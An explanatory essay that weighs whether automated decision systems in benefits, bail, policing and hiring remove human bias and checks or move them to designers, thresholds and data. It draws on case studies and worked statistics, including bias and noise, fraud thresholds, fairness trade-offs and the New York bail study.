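# Do Automated Decision Systems Remove Human Bias and Checks and Balances, or Relocate Them?

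## The claim that software removes human bias, and how it can be tested

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that an official uses to decide. Public bodies use these systems to direct police patrols, evaluate teachers, inform bail and sentencing, and determine who qualifies for benefits. Employers use them to sort job applications. According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020), an official in the public sector usually makes the final decision, at least formally, though some systems decide alone.

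Organisations that introduce this software tend to promise savings and speed. Very often they also promise fairness, on the grounds that the people who used to decide were prejudiced, inconsistent, tired or open to pressure, and the software will not be. Critics reply that the prejudice has only moved to the people who design the system, and that removing the officials also removed the people who could notice a mistake and refuse to go along with it.

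### The case for replacing human deciders

Politicians make the boldest version of the claim. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot named Diella as a cabinet minister who would award all public contracts. He said it would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption" (Reuters, *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption*, 2025). He also described Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). According to O'Sullivan's *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (2026), the Dutch government had similarly presented its childcare benefits fraud system as objective scoring in place of officials' discretion.

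The scholarly version of the claim is more careful and harder to answer. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) begins with a long list of flaws in human decision-making. People can hold only a little in working memory, and they miss things when tired. They look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, give too much weight to recent and vivid events, and judge differently by race and gender without meaning to. Committees often make this worse, because members suppress dissent or leave the work to each other. The paper links these flaws to government records, which show that American judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race and that disability benefit awards differ markedly from one official to the next.

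They contrast this with a single algorithm that applies the same rule across a whole country. It should produce more uniform results, and correcting an error in one program is easier than retraining thousands of officials. It may also find things that people miss. They cite an estimate that machine learning could help environmental regulators identify up to 600 percent more violators of water pollution rules. And because software has no private interests, they think it may serve the public more faithfully than an official would.

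In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) ask whether human or digital algorithms will work better, so a digital system need not be perfect to be the better choice. This standard seems right, and a critic who counts only the failures of software, and not those of officials, has not answered it. But it also makes Coglianese and Lai's claim much narrower than Rama's. They accept that a model can pick up human bias from past data and add errors of its own, and they would automate only where an agency has the resources, a precise goal, enough data, and data that fit the people the system will judge.

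Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) argue in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that algorithms generally outperform people, either at forecasting or at making the best decision for a specified goal. Much depends on that goal, which somebody has to specify.

### The two halves of the objection

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the law scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and think it is far too optimistic for decisions about people. The case against it has two parts, which people often treat as one.

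People still have to choose the values that software applies. Coglianese and Lai explain that a learning algorithm can only pursue a goal that someone has written as mathematics, so telling it to be "fair" is not enough. Someone must specify, for example, that favourable outcomes should fall across racial groups in proportion to the pool of applicants, and decide how much accuracy to give up for this. They think this precision improves accountability, because a vague statute lets officials hide their real aims. O'Sullivan argues that political choices made at this step are treated as engineering. His examples are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure. A designer may use frequent changes of address as a sign that someone is unreliable, when they may only show that the person is poor or has migrated.

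Both readings can be true of the same system. The main question is whether anyone outside the organisation can see the specification and challenge it, which mathematical precision does not guarantee.

The other half concerns the people whom software replaces. In *Beware of Government by AI*, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh (2026) imagine a single mother whose childcare benefit stops after software flags her bank activity. Her appeal takes her from one automated system to another while her rent is due. They argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while a system's mistake can harm thousands before anyone notices, and each of them then has to prove their innocence. These problems would arise even if the software were unbiased and its errors were random.

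People are still responsible for Albania's virtual minister, Diella. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for it, and a month after the announcement there was no evidence that Diella decided anything, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Prosecutors later accused senior officials at the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Those tenders did not include Diella's development, and the prosecutors had indicted nobody by August 2026, so the case proves nothing about the chatbot. It does suggest that if Diella ever did award contracts, a dishonest bidder would approach the agency's senior officials.

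### Bias, noise, discretion, checks and accountability in one benefit claim

An imaginary warehouse worker hurts her back and claims a disability benefit. An official reads her form and her doctor's letter, decides whether she can still work, and sets the amount.

Bias is error that leans consistently in one direction, here usually against one group of people. For example, the official might doubt back pain in women more than in men who bring the same letter. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. For example, the worker might get her benefit only because her file went to one official rather than another.

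A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose the right award is 100 euros a week. One official would give 80 and another 120. Their average error is zero, so as a pair they have no bias, only noise. A system gives 90 every time, which is no noise and a bias of minus 10. A common statistical measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error, equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the average squared distance from the mean):

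- officials: 0² + 20² = 400
- system: 10² + 0² = 100

By this measure the system is four times better than the officials, but only the system is biased. A study can therefore show that software is more accurate and more consistent than officials without showing that it is less biased. However, the system's bias is easy to spot and quick to repair, because the shortfall is exactly 10 euros in every case.

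Discretion is the freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules allow. For example, if the rules require someone to be "unable to work", an official decides whether that covers a person who can sit for two hours but not three. Discretion lets prejudice into decisions, but it also lets an official respond to a fact for which the form has no box. Legislators can openly give this discretion to software. An Australian bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (July 2026).

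A check is a person or body able to stop, correct or expose someone else's decision. The worker's file goes through several checks, including a supervisor, a tribunal and perhaps a journalist. The official is also a check, since she can refuse an instruction from her ministry that she believes is unlawful.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) gives accountability a stricter meaning than it has in everyday use, defining it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the worker's claim, the actor is the official and the forum might be a tribunal. The official would explain why she refused the claim, and the tribunal could ask questions such as "Did you read the doctor's letter?" The consequences range from a reprimand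 to a reversal of the decision. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he includes informal ones such as bad publicity, along with a forum's power to block or amend the decision. An agency that published its source code online would be transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody would have to answer to a forum.

If software replaces the official, someone or something else must be the actor in Bovens's definition. Busuioc, who applies that definition to algorithms, is firm that it cannot be the software, and that responsibility stays with the companies that supply the system and the public bodies that buy and use it. Where an official still signs the decision, she adds, the account has to cover both how the system reached its output and what the official did with it. The principle is sound, but in practice the person who could explain the worker's score may be a contractor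 whom no claimant or tribunal ever meets.

### Six places where a human choice can sit

An official who decides alone makes many of the choices herself, within legal limits. Automation divides those choices among people who may never speak to each other.

| Place | What someone chooses | In the worker's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The quantity that the system predicts, as a stand-in for what the organisation cares about | "Unable to work" becomes "still off work after a year" |
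| Data | The past cases and the facts that the system uses | Old awards, including those that biased officials made |
| Rule | How the facts combine into a result | How many points she gets for being unable to lift a box |
| Threshold | The score at which the system acts | 60 points out of 100 for an award |
| Override | Whether a person may depart from the output | An assessor may, or may not, award the benefit at 55 points |
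| Appeal | Who can reopen the decision, and what they may examine | A tribunal looks at the scoring itself, or only at whether the entries were correct |

The threshold looks technical, so it usually gets less suspicion than it deserves. Raising it from 60 to 65 saves money without any official personally refusing anyone. It also means fewer payments to people who do not qualify and more refusals of people who do. Whoever sets the threshold is making a moral judgment about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one wrongful payment.

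Automated systems differ in how far people can override them. Coglianese and Lai distinguish output that is one input among others, output that stands unless a person changes it, and output that is final unless a court intervenes. A government can choose the last of these even where people still collect the information, as Australia did with an aged-care tool that assessors cannot overrule.

How visible these choices are depends on the kind of software. In a fixed-rule system, a person wrote every rule, so a lawyer can in principle read the rules and compare them with the statute. A trained model works out its own rules from past cases, so the most important choices are the target and the data. Newer language-model agents take instructions in ordinary words and carry out a chain of actions. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* reports that the United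 Arab Emirates wants to run half of its government services on such agents within two years, to make them faster and more responsive. Coglianese and Lai's argument from precision applies much less well to agents, because an agency can tell an agent to "be fair" without defining the word, and the agent may handle the same file differently on two occasions, which brings noise back.

### What would count as evidence

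Automation can remove, reduce, or relocate an existing bias or check, or create a new one.

To show that a bias is gone, an investigator needs the correct answers for a set of claims from a source independent of the officials and the system, such as a later medical examination. The investigator must then show that the officials' errors tended to disadvantage one group and that the final outcomes under the new system, including appeals, do not. Few studies can meet this test. A reduction in bias is easier to show, since errors measured the same way before and after the change should disadvantage that group less. To test for noise, the investigator can give the same file to several officials, then enter it into the system several times.

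Relocation is easy to mistake for no change. Suppose officials used to refuse women with back pain because they doubted them, and a model trained on those refusals now refuses them too. The refusal rate may hardly change, but the remedy does. Retraining the officials would once have removed the disparity and now has no effect, while retraining the model on corrected records works. Bias can therefore be located by finding which of the six places someone has to alter before the outcome changes. A check can be located by finding who now catches the errors that officials used to catch at their desks. If nobody does, the check has been lost. If a tribunal does, the check has moved, although the claimant may have gone months without money in the meantime.

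Automated systems can introduce biases and checks that had no counterpart in the old process. Busuioc warns of bias that arises from the interaction between person and system. An official might, for instance, follow a high risk score when the claimant is foreign and ignore it otherwise, so that neither the official's old habits nor the model's errors would explain the result. As for checks, Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that the Emirates have built a "control tower" that logs what every federal AI agent does, for continuous audit by people and other AI systems. No ministry ever had such a record of its clerks' work. By Bovens's definition, the log is only information until a forum can use it to question a minister.

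Testing is harder because governments rarely change one thing at a time. If a ministry tightens its rules and cuts its staff in the same month it installs the software, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects. Coglianese and Lai recommend a pilot in which officials and the algorithm work in tandem for a while. If both decide the same claims, the pilot is a good way to compare their bias and noise, but it is a poor test of whether checks survive automation, because the officials are still there to object.

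That is the main reason to judge bias and checks separately. Bias affects the outcomes of ordinary cases, so a large enough set of records can reveal it. A check is a power that someone may hold for years without using, so its absence may go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong. A low error rate does not show that anyone could intervene if the rate rose. Reducing bias can also weaken checks, because both depend on discretion, which allows one official to disbelieve a woman in pain and another to refuse an unlawful order. A ministry that abolishes discretion may well make fairer decisions this year, but then have nobody able to refuse when a later minister wants to raise the threshold in breach of the statute.

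## Theory: where human choices go when a decision is automated

When an organisation takes discretion away from its officials, someone else usually gains it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argue in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that it goes to the people who design the software, and ask who those people answer to.

### From officials to designers

Their main example is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials once decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They sometimes had to guess the income of a shopkeeper who kept poor accounts. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

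The department began to use computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. It needed fixed categories of decision to print them from a template, and it needed the same facts about every applicant to sort them into those categories. Each automated step therefore pushed the department to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. From 1986, under a new and very detailed statute, clerks only typed in the forms, and nobody personally assessed an application unless the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own data, so the clerks' jobs started to disappear as well.

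Bovens and Zouridis call the old department a street-level bureaucracy, a term from Michael Lipsky, who studied public workers with wide discretion over the citizens they meet. The button-pressers and clerks worked in a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, employees build and maintain systems, and hardly anyone handles individual cases.

Officials lost their discretion over speeding fines in the same way, but faster. Until 1990, a police officer could give a warning instead of a fine, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing. Then cameras and a central collection agency took over, with a fixed fine for each offence, and the law no longer let anyone take a missing sign into account.

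Bovens and Zouridis accept much of the case for automation. Software isn't influenced by seeing who came by car, and they think it comes close to applying the law perfectly. But people still have to decide what vague words in the statute mean, which definitions to use and which databases to link. Bovens and Zouridis regard the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who make these choices as the new equivalents of street-level officials. In the student finance system, for example, the designers built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected.

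This history of two agencies in one country does not measure bias before and after automation. The two scholars limit their claim to large agencies that decide thousands of routine cases under if-then rules, and they leave open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. The law also changed in both cases. Parliament wrote the detailed grants statute, and speeding moved from criminal to administrative law. Some of the officials' discretion therefore moved to the legislature, where anyone could see it, while the system's designers decided what the legislature had left vague.

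### Rules that nobody enacted

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argues that programmers often make new law without meaning to. An American agency that wants a new rule must usually publish a draft, invite public comments, and issue a final version that answers them and gives reasons. A programmer who changes a rule while coding it does none of this, and the agency's own managers may never notice.

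Citron gives several reasons why rules change when programmers turn them into code. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, programmers rarely know much about benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are the easiest to code. For example, federal law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps (help with buying food), with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. If a programmer codes the three-month limit but leaves out the exceptions, the system applies a stricter rule than the one Congress passed.

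Her main case is Colorado's benefits system, which went live in September 2004. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that were not in any law. Another violated state law by cutting off food stamps to people with past drug problems. At least one mistake helped claimants, by giving food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The share of the state's food stamp decisions that were wrong rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to about 7.4 percent a year after it, when the national figure was about 5.5 percent. This is a large rise, although a new system is likely to make more errors in its first year.

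In Florida the change was even harder to see. In 2005 the menu on the state's online benefits form had no option for relatives claiming on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. No official refused them, and caseworkers could not override the menu because the form was the only way to apply.

Citron accepts that some of these errors are bugs rather than new rules. She thinks an agency can correct a plain mistake, such as the cancer limits, without consulting the public. She is more troubled by cases where the programmers filled a gap. Colorado's system asked applicants for food stamps whether they were beggars, and she argues that this may have amounted to a new rule. Software would apply a policy in every case. A federal appeals court she cites held that an agency had in effect adopted a rule when it followed a supposedly non-binding policy in about 292 of 300 cases.

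Citron also acknowledges that front-line officials have always made unofficial policy when official policy was ambiguous, also without consulting the public. But automated policy can reach more people, because a line of code in Colorado's system applied to the whole state, while a habit in one county office affects that county's claimants. Automation may also shape the law before anyone writes it. Citron reports a Massachusetts legal services worker's account that IT specialists had talked an agency out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate.

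### An exception for one person, or a change for everyone

An official can soften a rule for one person alone, but a designer can soften it only by changing the system for everyone whose data look the same. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) treats this asymmetry as one reason welfare systems drift towards controlling claimants more easily than they drift back.

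The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an example of what a designer can fail to foresee. A system for deciding who should get a state-funded caregiver included a question about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one claimant had none, because the claimant was an amputee. Almost any official who met the claimant would have known to take the amputation into account, but the form had no place for it.

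Officials who can no longer bend a rule may find other ways round it. When Colorado's programmers were slow to correct the faulty rules, caseworkers entered fictitious data to work around the system's errors. This probably helped some claimants, but it also put false information into the records that any later investigation of the system would have to rely on.

The asymmetry also has an advantage, because a designer who corrects a rule helps even people who would never have complained. But the designer does not meet the claimants and has to hear about the problem from somebody else. Even that may not be enough, since Colorado took years to repair the cancer rule after newspapers reported it.

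Bovens and Zouridis suggest hardship clauses, which let officials depart from the rules when the rules produce a plainly unjust result. They also suggest guaranteeing that a member of staff will assess anyone's situation on request. These measures give discretion back to officials, but only for people who know they can ask.

### What consistency removes

As in the warehouse worker's claim, mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures noise. A little algebra shows why. Let y be the correct award for a certain kind of claim, D the award that a particular official makes, and m the average award that officials make for such claims. Then:

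D − y = (m − y) + (D − m)

Square both sides and take the average over all officials. The cross term, 2(m − y)(D − m), drops out because D − m averages zero. This leaves:

mean squared error = (m − y)² + average of (D − m)² = bias² + noise

A system that gives the same award every time sets the noise to zero and does nothing to the bias.

Suppose that women with a certain back injury should get 100 euros a week. Officials give them 88 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 20. The mean squared error is 12² + 20² = 544. If a ministry trains a model on these awards and the model learns the average perfectly, every woman will get 88 and the error will fall to 144. The ministry could truthfully say it had cut the error by almost three quarters, but women would still get 12 euros a week too little on average.

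How far this applies depends on what the ministry automates. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three cases. Programmers may translate written rules into code, which keeps any bias in the rules. They may train a model to imitate officials' judgement, as in the example above. Or they may train it to predict an outcome, such as whether a claimant is back at work a year later. Only a model trained in this last way could do better than the officials' average, though a poorly chosen outcome introduces its own bias.

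### A value judgement in a number

Squared error also penalizes a 20-euro overpayment as much as a 20-euro underpayment. An agency may consider one worse than the other, and in a yes-or-no decision it has to choose how to weigh the two kinds of error.

Consider a model that gives each benefit claim a probability q of being fraudulent, and suppose that the probabilities are accurate. If the agency accuses the claimant, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, and a false positive has a cost, c_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, it misses a fraud with probability q, and a false negative has a cost, c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accusing is the cheaper choice when (1 − q) × c_FP is less than q × c_FN, which rearranges to:

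q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the best threshold. If a missed fraud is treated as four times as bad as a wrongful accusation, the threshold is 0.2. If those weights are reversed, it is 0.8. A claimant with a 0.5 probability of fraud is accused under the first threshold but not the second, although the model and data are the same. Among claimants just above the 0.2 threshold, about four in five are innocent.

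Data cannot establish that a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongful accusation. Someone sets that ratio, even if nobody discusses it. A programmer who leaves the threshold at the common default of 0.5 has assumed that the two errors are equally bad. Human investigators also act on some threshold, but it varies between investigators, and they have probably never written it down.

Dedyaev's study of six American welfare systems concludes that the decisive feature is whether the state or the claimant bears the cost of a false positive. Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention system puts the cost on the state. Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, put it on claimants and falsely accused tens of thousands of them. Six cases are too few to establish how common either pattern is, but the formula suggests why it would matter who bears the cost. Suppose a wrongful accusation costs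 4 in total and a missed fraud costs 1, so the threshold should be 0.8. If claimants bear fifteen sixteenths of the cost of a wrongful accusation, the agency bears only 0.25, and its own best threshold is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. The agency could settle on that threshold without anyone there being callous, if its staff counted only the costs in their own budget.

### Fairness measures that conflict

One might hope to settle the matter by requiring the system to treat groups equally. There are several ways to measure equal treatment, however, and in most real situations they cannot all hold at once. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Her result applies equally to fraud. It links four quantities for any group:

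- p, the base rate: the share of the group's claims that are fraudulent
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of fraudulent claims that the system misses
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of honest claimants whom it flags

The identity is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In each of two hypothetical groups of 3,000 claimants, 60 percent of flags are correct (PPV 0.6) and the system misses 30 percent of frauds (FNR 0.3). Only the base rates of fraud differ, and both are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

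| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fraudulent claims | 1,500 | 600 |
| Frauds that the system flags (70 percent) | 1,050 | 420 |
| All flags (of which 60 percent are right) | 1,750 | 700 |
| Honest claimants with a flag | 700 | 280 |
| All honest claimants | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.12 |

An honest person in group A is four times as likely to be falsely accused as an honest person in group B, even though the system treats the groups identically by two reasonable standards. A flag is equally likely to be correct in each group, and fraudsters in each have the same chance of escaping detection.

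The designers can equalise the false positive rates, but the groups will then differ in another way. If they lower group A's rate to 0.12 and keep flags equally reliable for both groups, the system will catch only 17.5 percent of group A's frauds, against 70 percent of group B's. If they instead keep the catch rate at 70 percent for both, about 86 percent of group A's flags will be right, against 60 percent of group B's. Investigators would then have reason to take a flag on someone from group A more seriously. The conflict disappears only in special cases, mainly when the base rates are equal or the system never flags an honest person.

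Someone therefore has to choose which aim matters more. An investigator may care most that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, while an honest claimant in group A will care about her own chance of being accused. The identity gives no reason to prefer either. It is arithmetic, so it applies to human officials as much as to software, and an official with the same error rates would produce the same table without knowing it. The base rates may also be unreliable, because an agency usually estimates them from frauds it has already found, and it finds more where it has looked harder.

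### Ten deciders or one

Consistency has another drawback that these formulas don't include, because it appears only across several deciders. If a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each has an independent 0.2 chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten buy the same screening software, with the same error rate, the chance is 0.2.

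Suppose qualified applicants each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. Applicants get two wrongful rejections on average whether the employers decide independently or share the same software, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. The software changes how the rejections are distributed among applicants. With independent employers, about 89 percent of applicants get at least one wrongful rejection, and almost nobody gets ten. With shared software, 80 percent get none and 20 percent get all ten. Someone who needs only one job is far better off with the independent employers. The comparison is less clear for decisions where every refusal does lasting harm.

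In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman ask when arbitrary decisions are morally wrong. As the chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains, they distinguish decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent from decisions that consistently follow a rule with no good reason behind it. The chapter's example of the second kind is a coach who picks a running team by the colour of people's shoes. Software can make decisions consistent and still apply a baseless rule in every case. Creel and Hellman think that one firm's arbitrary rejection is usually not a serious wrong, because the applicant can go elsewhere, but that it becomes a serious wrong when the same arbitrary rule shuts her out of a broad range of opportunities.

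Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found that shared software can harm employers too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), they model firms that compete for the same applicants. Each firm can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgement. Under some conditions, each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, yet together they hire weaker candidates than if all had relied on their own judgement. Independent judgement helps because a second firm may recognise a good candidate whom the first misjudged.

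The figure of one in ten million makes human deciders look better than they are, because real employers share prejudices and so their mistakes are not independent. An applicant with a foreign name may well meet the same prejudice at all ten. The comparison also changes for public benefits, where there is normally only one agency and the independent deciders are the different officials who might see a claim when someone applies again or asks for a review. If the same software handles the new application and the facts have not changed, it will give the same answer, so a second opinion has to come from outside the system.

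### Whether the relocated choices are easier to inspect

Officials had thresholds and error rates long before software did, but nobody could look them up. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms could therefore make discrimination easier to detect. An employer who rejects a woman can give a false reason, and may even believe it, and nobody can test how he would have judged the same application with a man's name on it. An investigator can run almost exactly that test on an algorithm, and can also find out what outcome the designers told it to predict and which past cases they trained it on. The paper makes its conclusion conditional on the law requiring organisations to keep these records and open them to inspection.

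*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that automated systems should be compared with bureaucracies rather than with a human mind. Bureaucracies have traditionally made hiring, credit and admissions decisions, using written rules and procedures for giving reasons and hearing challenges. Organisations adopted these protections because nobody can see inside an official's head. An automated system therefore has to be easier to inspect than an office with files and appeals, which is harder than being easier to inspect than a mind.

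Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that it passes. He argues that models become harder to understand as they become more accurate, until even experts may not know how the inputs produce the outputs. But an investigator can submit two files that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results without understanding the model, which weakens his objection. Waldman also wants independent tests of this general kind, and laws that permit them, so the disagreement is mostly about whether investigators can get the access they need to run them.

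The evidence from Colorado supports both sides. Citron could report more than 900 incorrect rules because the state had issued notes listing its corrections to the system. No one could have compiled such a list of several hundred caseworkers' mistaken beliefs, which supports Kleinberg, Ludwig and their colleagues. But neither Colorado's system nor the one in Texas kept an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. When Citron asked Colorado for the coded rules and the programmers' notes, she received only the corrections, so she could not tell whether a programmer or a policy official had come up with the question asking applicants if they were beggars. Texas refused a request for its system's data model, and the state's attorney general agreed that releasing it would expose confidential client information. Citron finds this unconvincing because the coded rules contain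 no client data.

These examples are almost twenty years old, but the problem remains. In November 2024, 78 people from universities, government and industry met in Virginia to discuss how to make software accountable. In *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have yet to solve the core problem of how to make software produce, preserve and present evidence of its own behaviour. They also report that many organisations practise "symbolic compliance", in which their public claims and audit reports do not match what they do.

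Some of this difficulty is technical, particularly for systems that keep changing after their release, but much less so for fixed-rule benefits software. Citron expected audit trails to cost some money to build and little to run, and Australia had already embraced them by the time she wrote. An agency still has little reason to build one on its own initiative, because it pays for the audit trail and claimants use it to challenge the agency's decisions.

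## Past human decisions compared with what a model would have decided

The best evidence that software can decide better than officials comes from old case records. Researchers work out what a model would have decided from the same files and compare its decisions with the officials' decisions.

Psychologists made this comparison long before machine learning. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) contrasts two ways of using the same facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues, while in the mechanical method, a formula combines them. Across 136 studies, the formula almost always did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis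 pooling the results of many studies, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

But these early studies had a weakness. A study of hiring, for example, might look only at the people the firm had hired, because nobody knew how the others would have performed. A study of bail dealt with this problem most thoroughly.

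### Re-running New York's bail decisions

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, often by setting a sum of money that the defendant must post to go free. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied this decision in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* because the law makes it depend on a prediction. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

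The researchers obtained records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 defendants whom a judge had to release or detain. They set aside about a quarter of these cases for a final check, built the model on most of the rest, and tested it on cases it had not seen. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to estimate the probability that the defendant would miss a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for short, so their often-quoted figures for crime in New York measure missed court dates.

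Judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those they released missed a court date. They also released almost half of the defendants whom the model ranked among the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released from this group failed to appear. This doesn't prove that the judges made a mistake, because a judge who hates to jail people before trial might knowingly accept a high risk.

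### The selective labels problem

Another difficulty is that records of whether defendants came back to court exist only for those a judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem ("label" is the machine-learning term for a known outcome).

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 80, and 12 miss court. A researcher might assume that the other 20 would have missed court at the same 15 percent rate, which adds three more. But perhaps the judge jailed those 20 because they had gang tattoos, which the files don't mention, and all 20 would have missed court. In that case, if a model released all 100, 32 would miss court instead of the 15 the researcher predicted.

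The outcome is unknown only when the model would release someone the judge jailed. If the model would jail someone the judge released, the records show what that person did. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with a test in which the model could only jail more people, not release any.

The test relies on some judges being stricter than others. Cases in New York go to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next group jailed 6.6 percentage points more. If the second group had ranked defendants by risk as the model did, all their additional detainees could have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only about a third did. A high tolerance for risk cannot explain this, because a slightly less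 tolerant judge should start by jailing the riskiest people a lenient judge releases.

The second group's additional jailing reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Jailing the same number of additional people from the top of the model's ranking would have reduced them by 20.1 percent. This calculation starts with people whom the lenient judges released, so it doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done. It assumes that lenient judges weren't unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the files. To check this, the researchers trained a model only on the lenient judges' cases, and it accurately predicted the outcomes of the stricter judges' cases.

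The main figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranks everyone and releases some of the people whom judges jailed. For those people, the researchers used the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could jail about 42 percent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

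Kleinberg and colleagues then tested their result under a worst-case assumption. They assumed that the most lenient judges never jailed anyone who would have come back to court, so that every release beyond those judges' rate would end in a missed court date. Even then, following the model would cut missed court dates by 14.4 percent, or jailing by 18.5 percent. They repeated the analysis with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, counting re-arrests as well as missed court dates, and found reductions of 18.8 percent and 24.5 percent. These results make it hard to argue that the judges were predicting well.

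### Noise in the judges' decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested a model that only imitates the judges, which should remove most of the noise in their decisions but keep their bias. They trained this second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, using no data on who later missed court. They then simulated jailing defendants in order of how likely the model predicted judges were to jail them, starting with the most likely.

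This imitation of the judges did better than the judges themselves. It would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4 percent, compared with the second group's actual reduction of 9.9 percent. Across the four stricter groups, it achieved between a third and a half of the risk model's improvement. Models that imitated a single judge also beat the real judges, so the result doesn't depend on averaging many judges' opinions.

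Judges see things that the files leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court, but on average this seems to have made their predictions worse. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, they also made a more consistent mistake, giving too much weight to the seriousness of the current charge and too little to the defendant's record.

### Racial disparity under the judges and the model

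According to the abstract of the bail study, these gains come with a significant reduction in the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail, but that reduction doesn't happen by default. The table shows the results when the model jails as many people as the judges did.

| Who is released | Change in missed court dates | Black and Hispanic share of people in jail |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' choices | none | 88.9% |
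| The model's ranking | −24.7% | 90.1% |
| The model, held to the judges' racial shares | −24.6% | 88.9% |
| The model, with equal release rates for all races | −23.0% | 82.0% |

Without an added rule, the model slightly raises the share of jailed defendants who are Black or Hispanic. Lowering that share requires a rule that takes each defendant's race into account. The rule would add very few missed court dates, so a court that adopted the model without it could hardly claim that the higher share was mathematically unavoidable. The total number of people in jail matters too. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out that if the city used the model to jail 42 percent fewer people, Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most, because they account for nearly 90 percent of jail stays.

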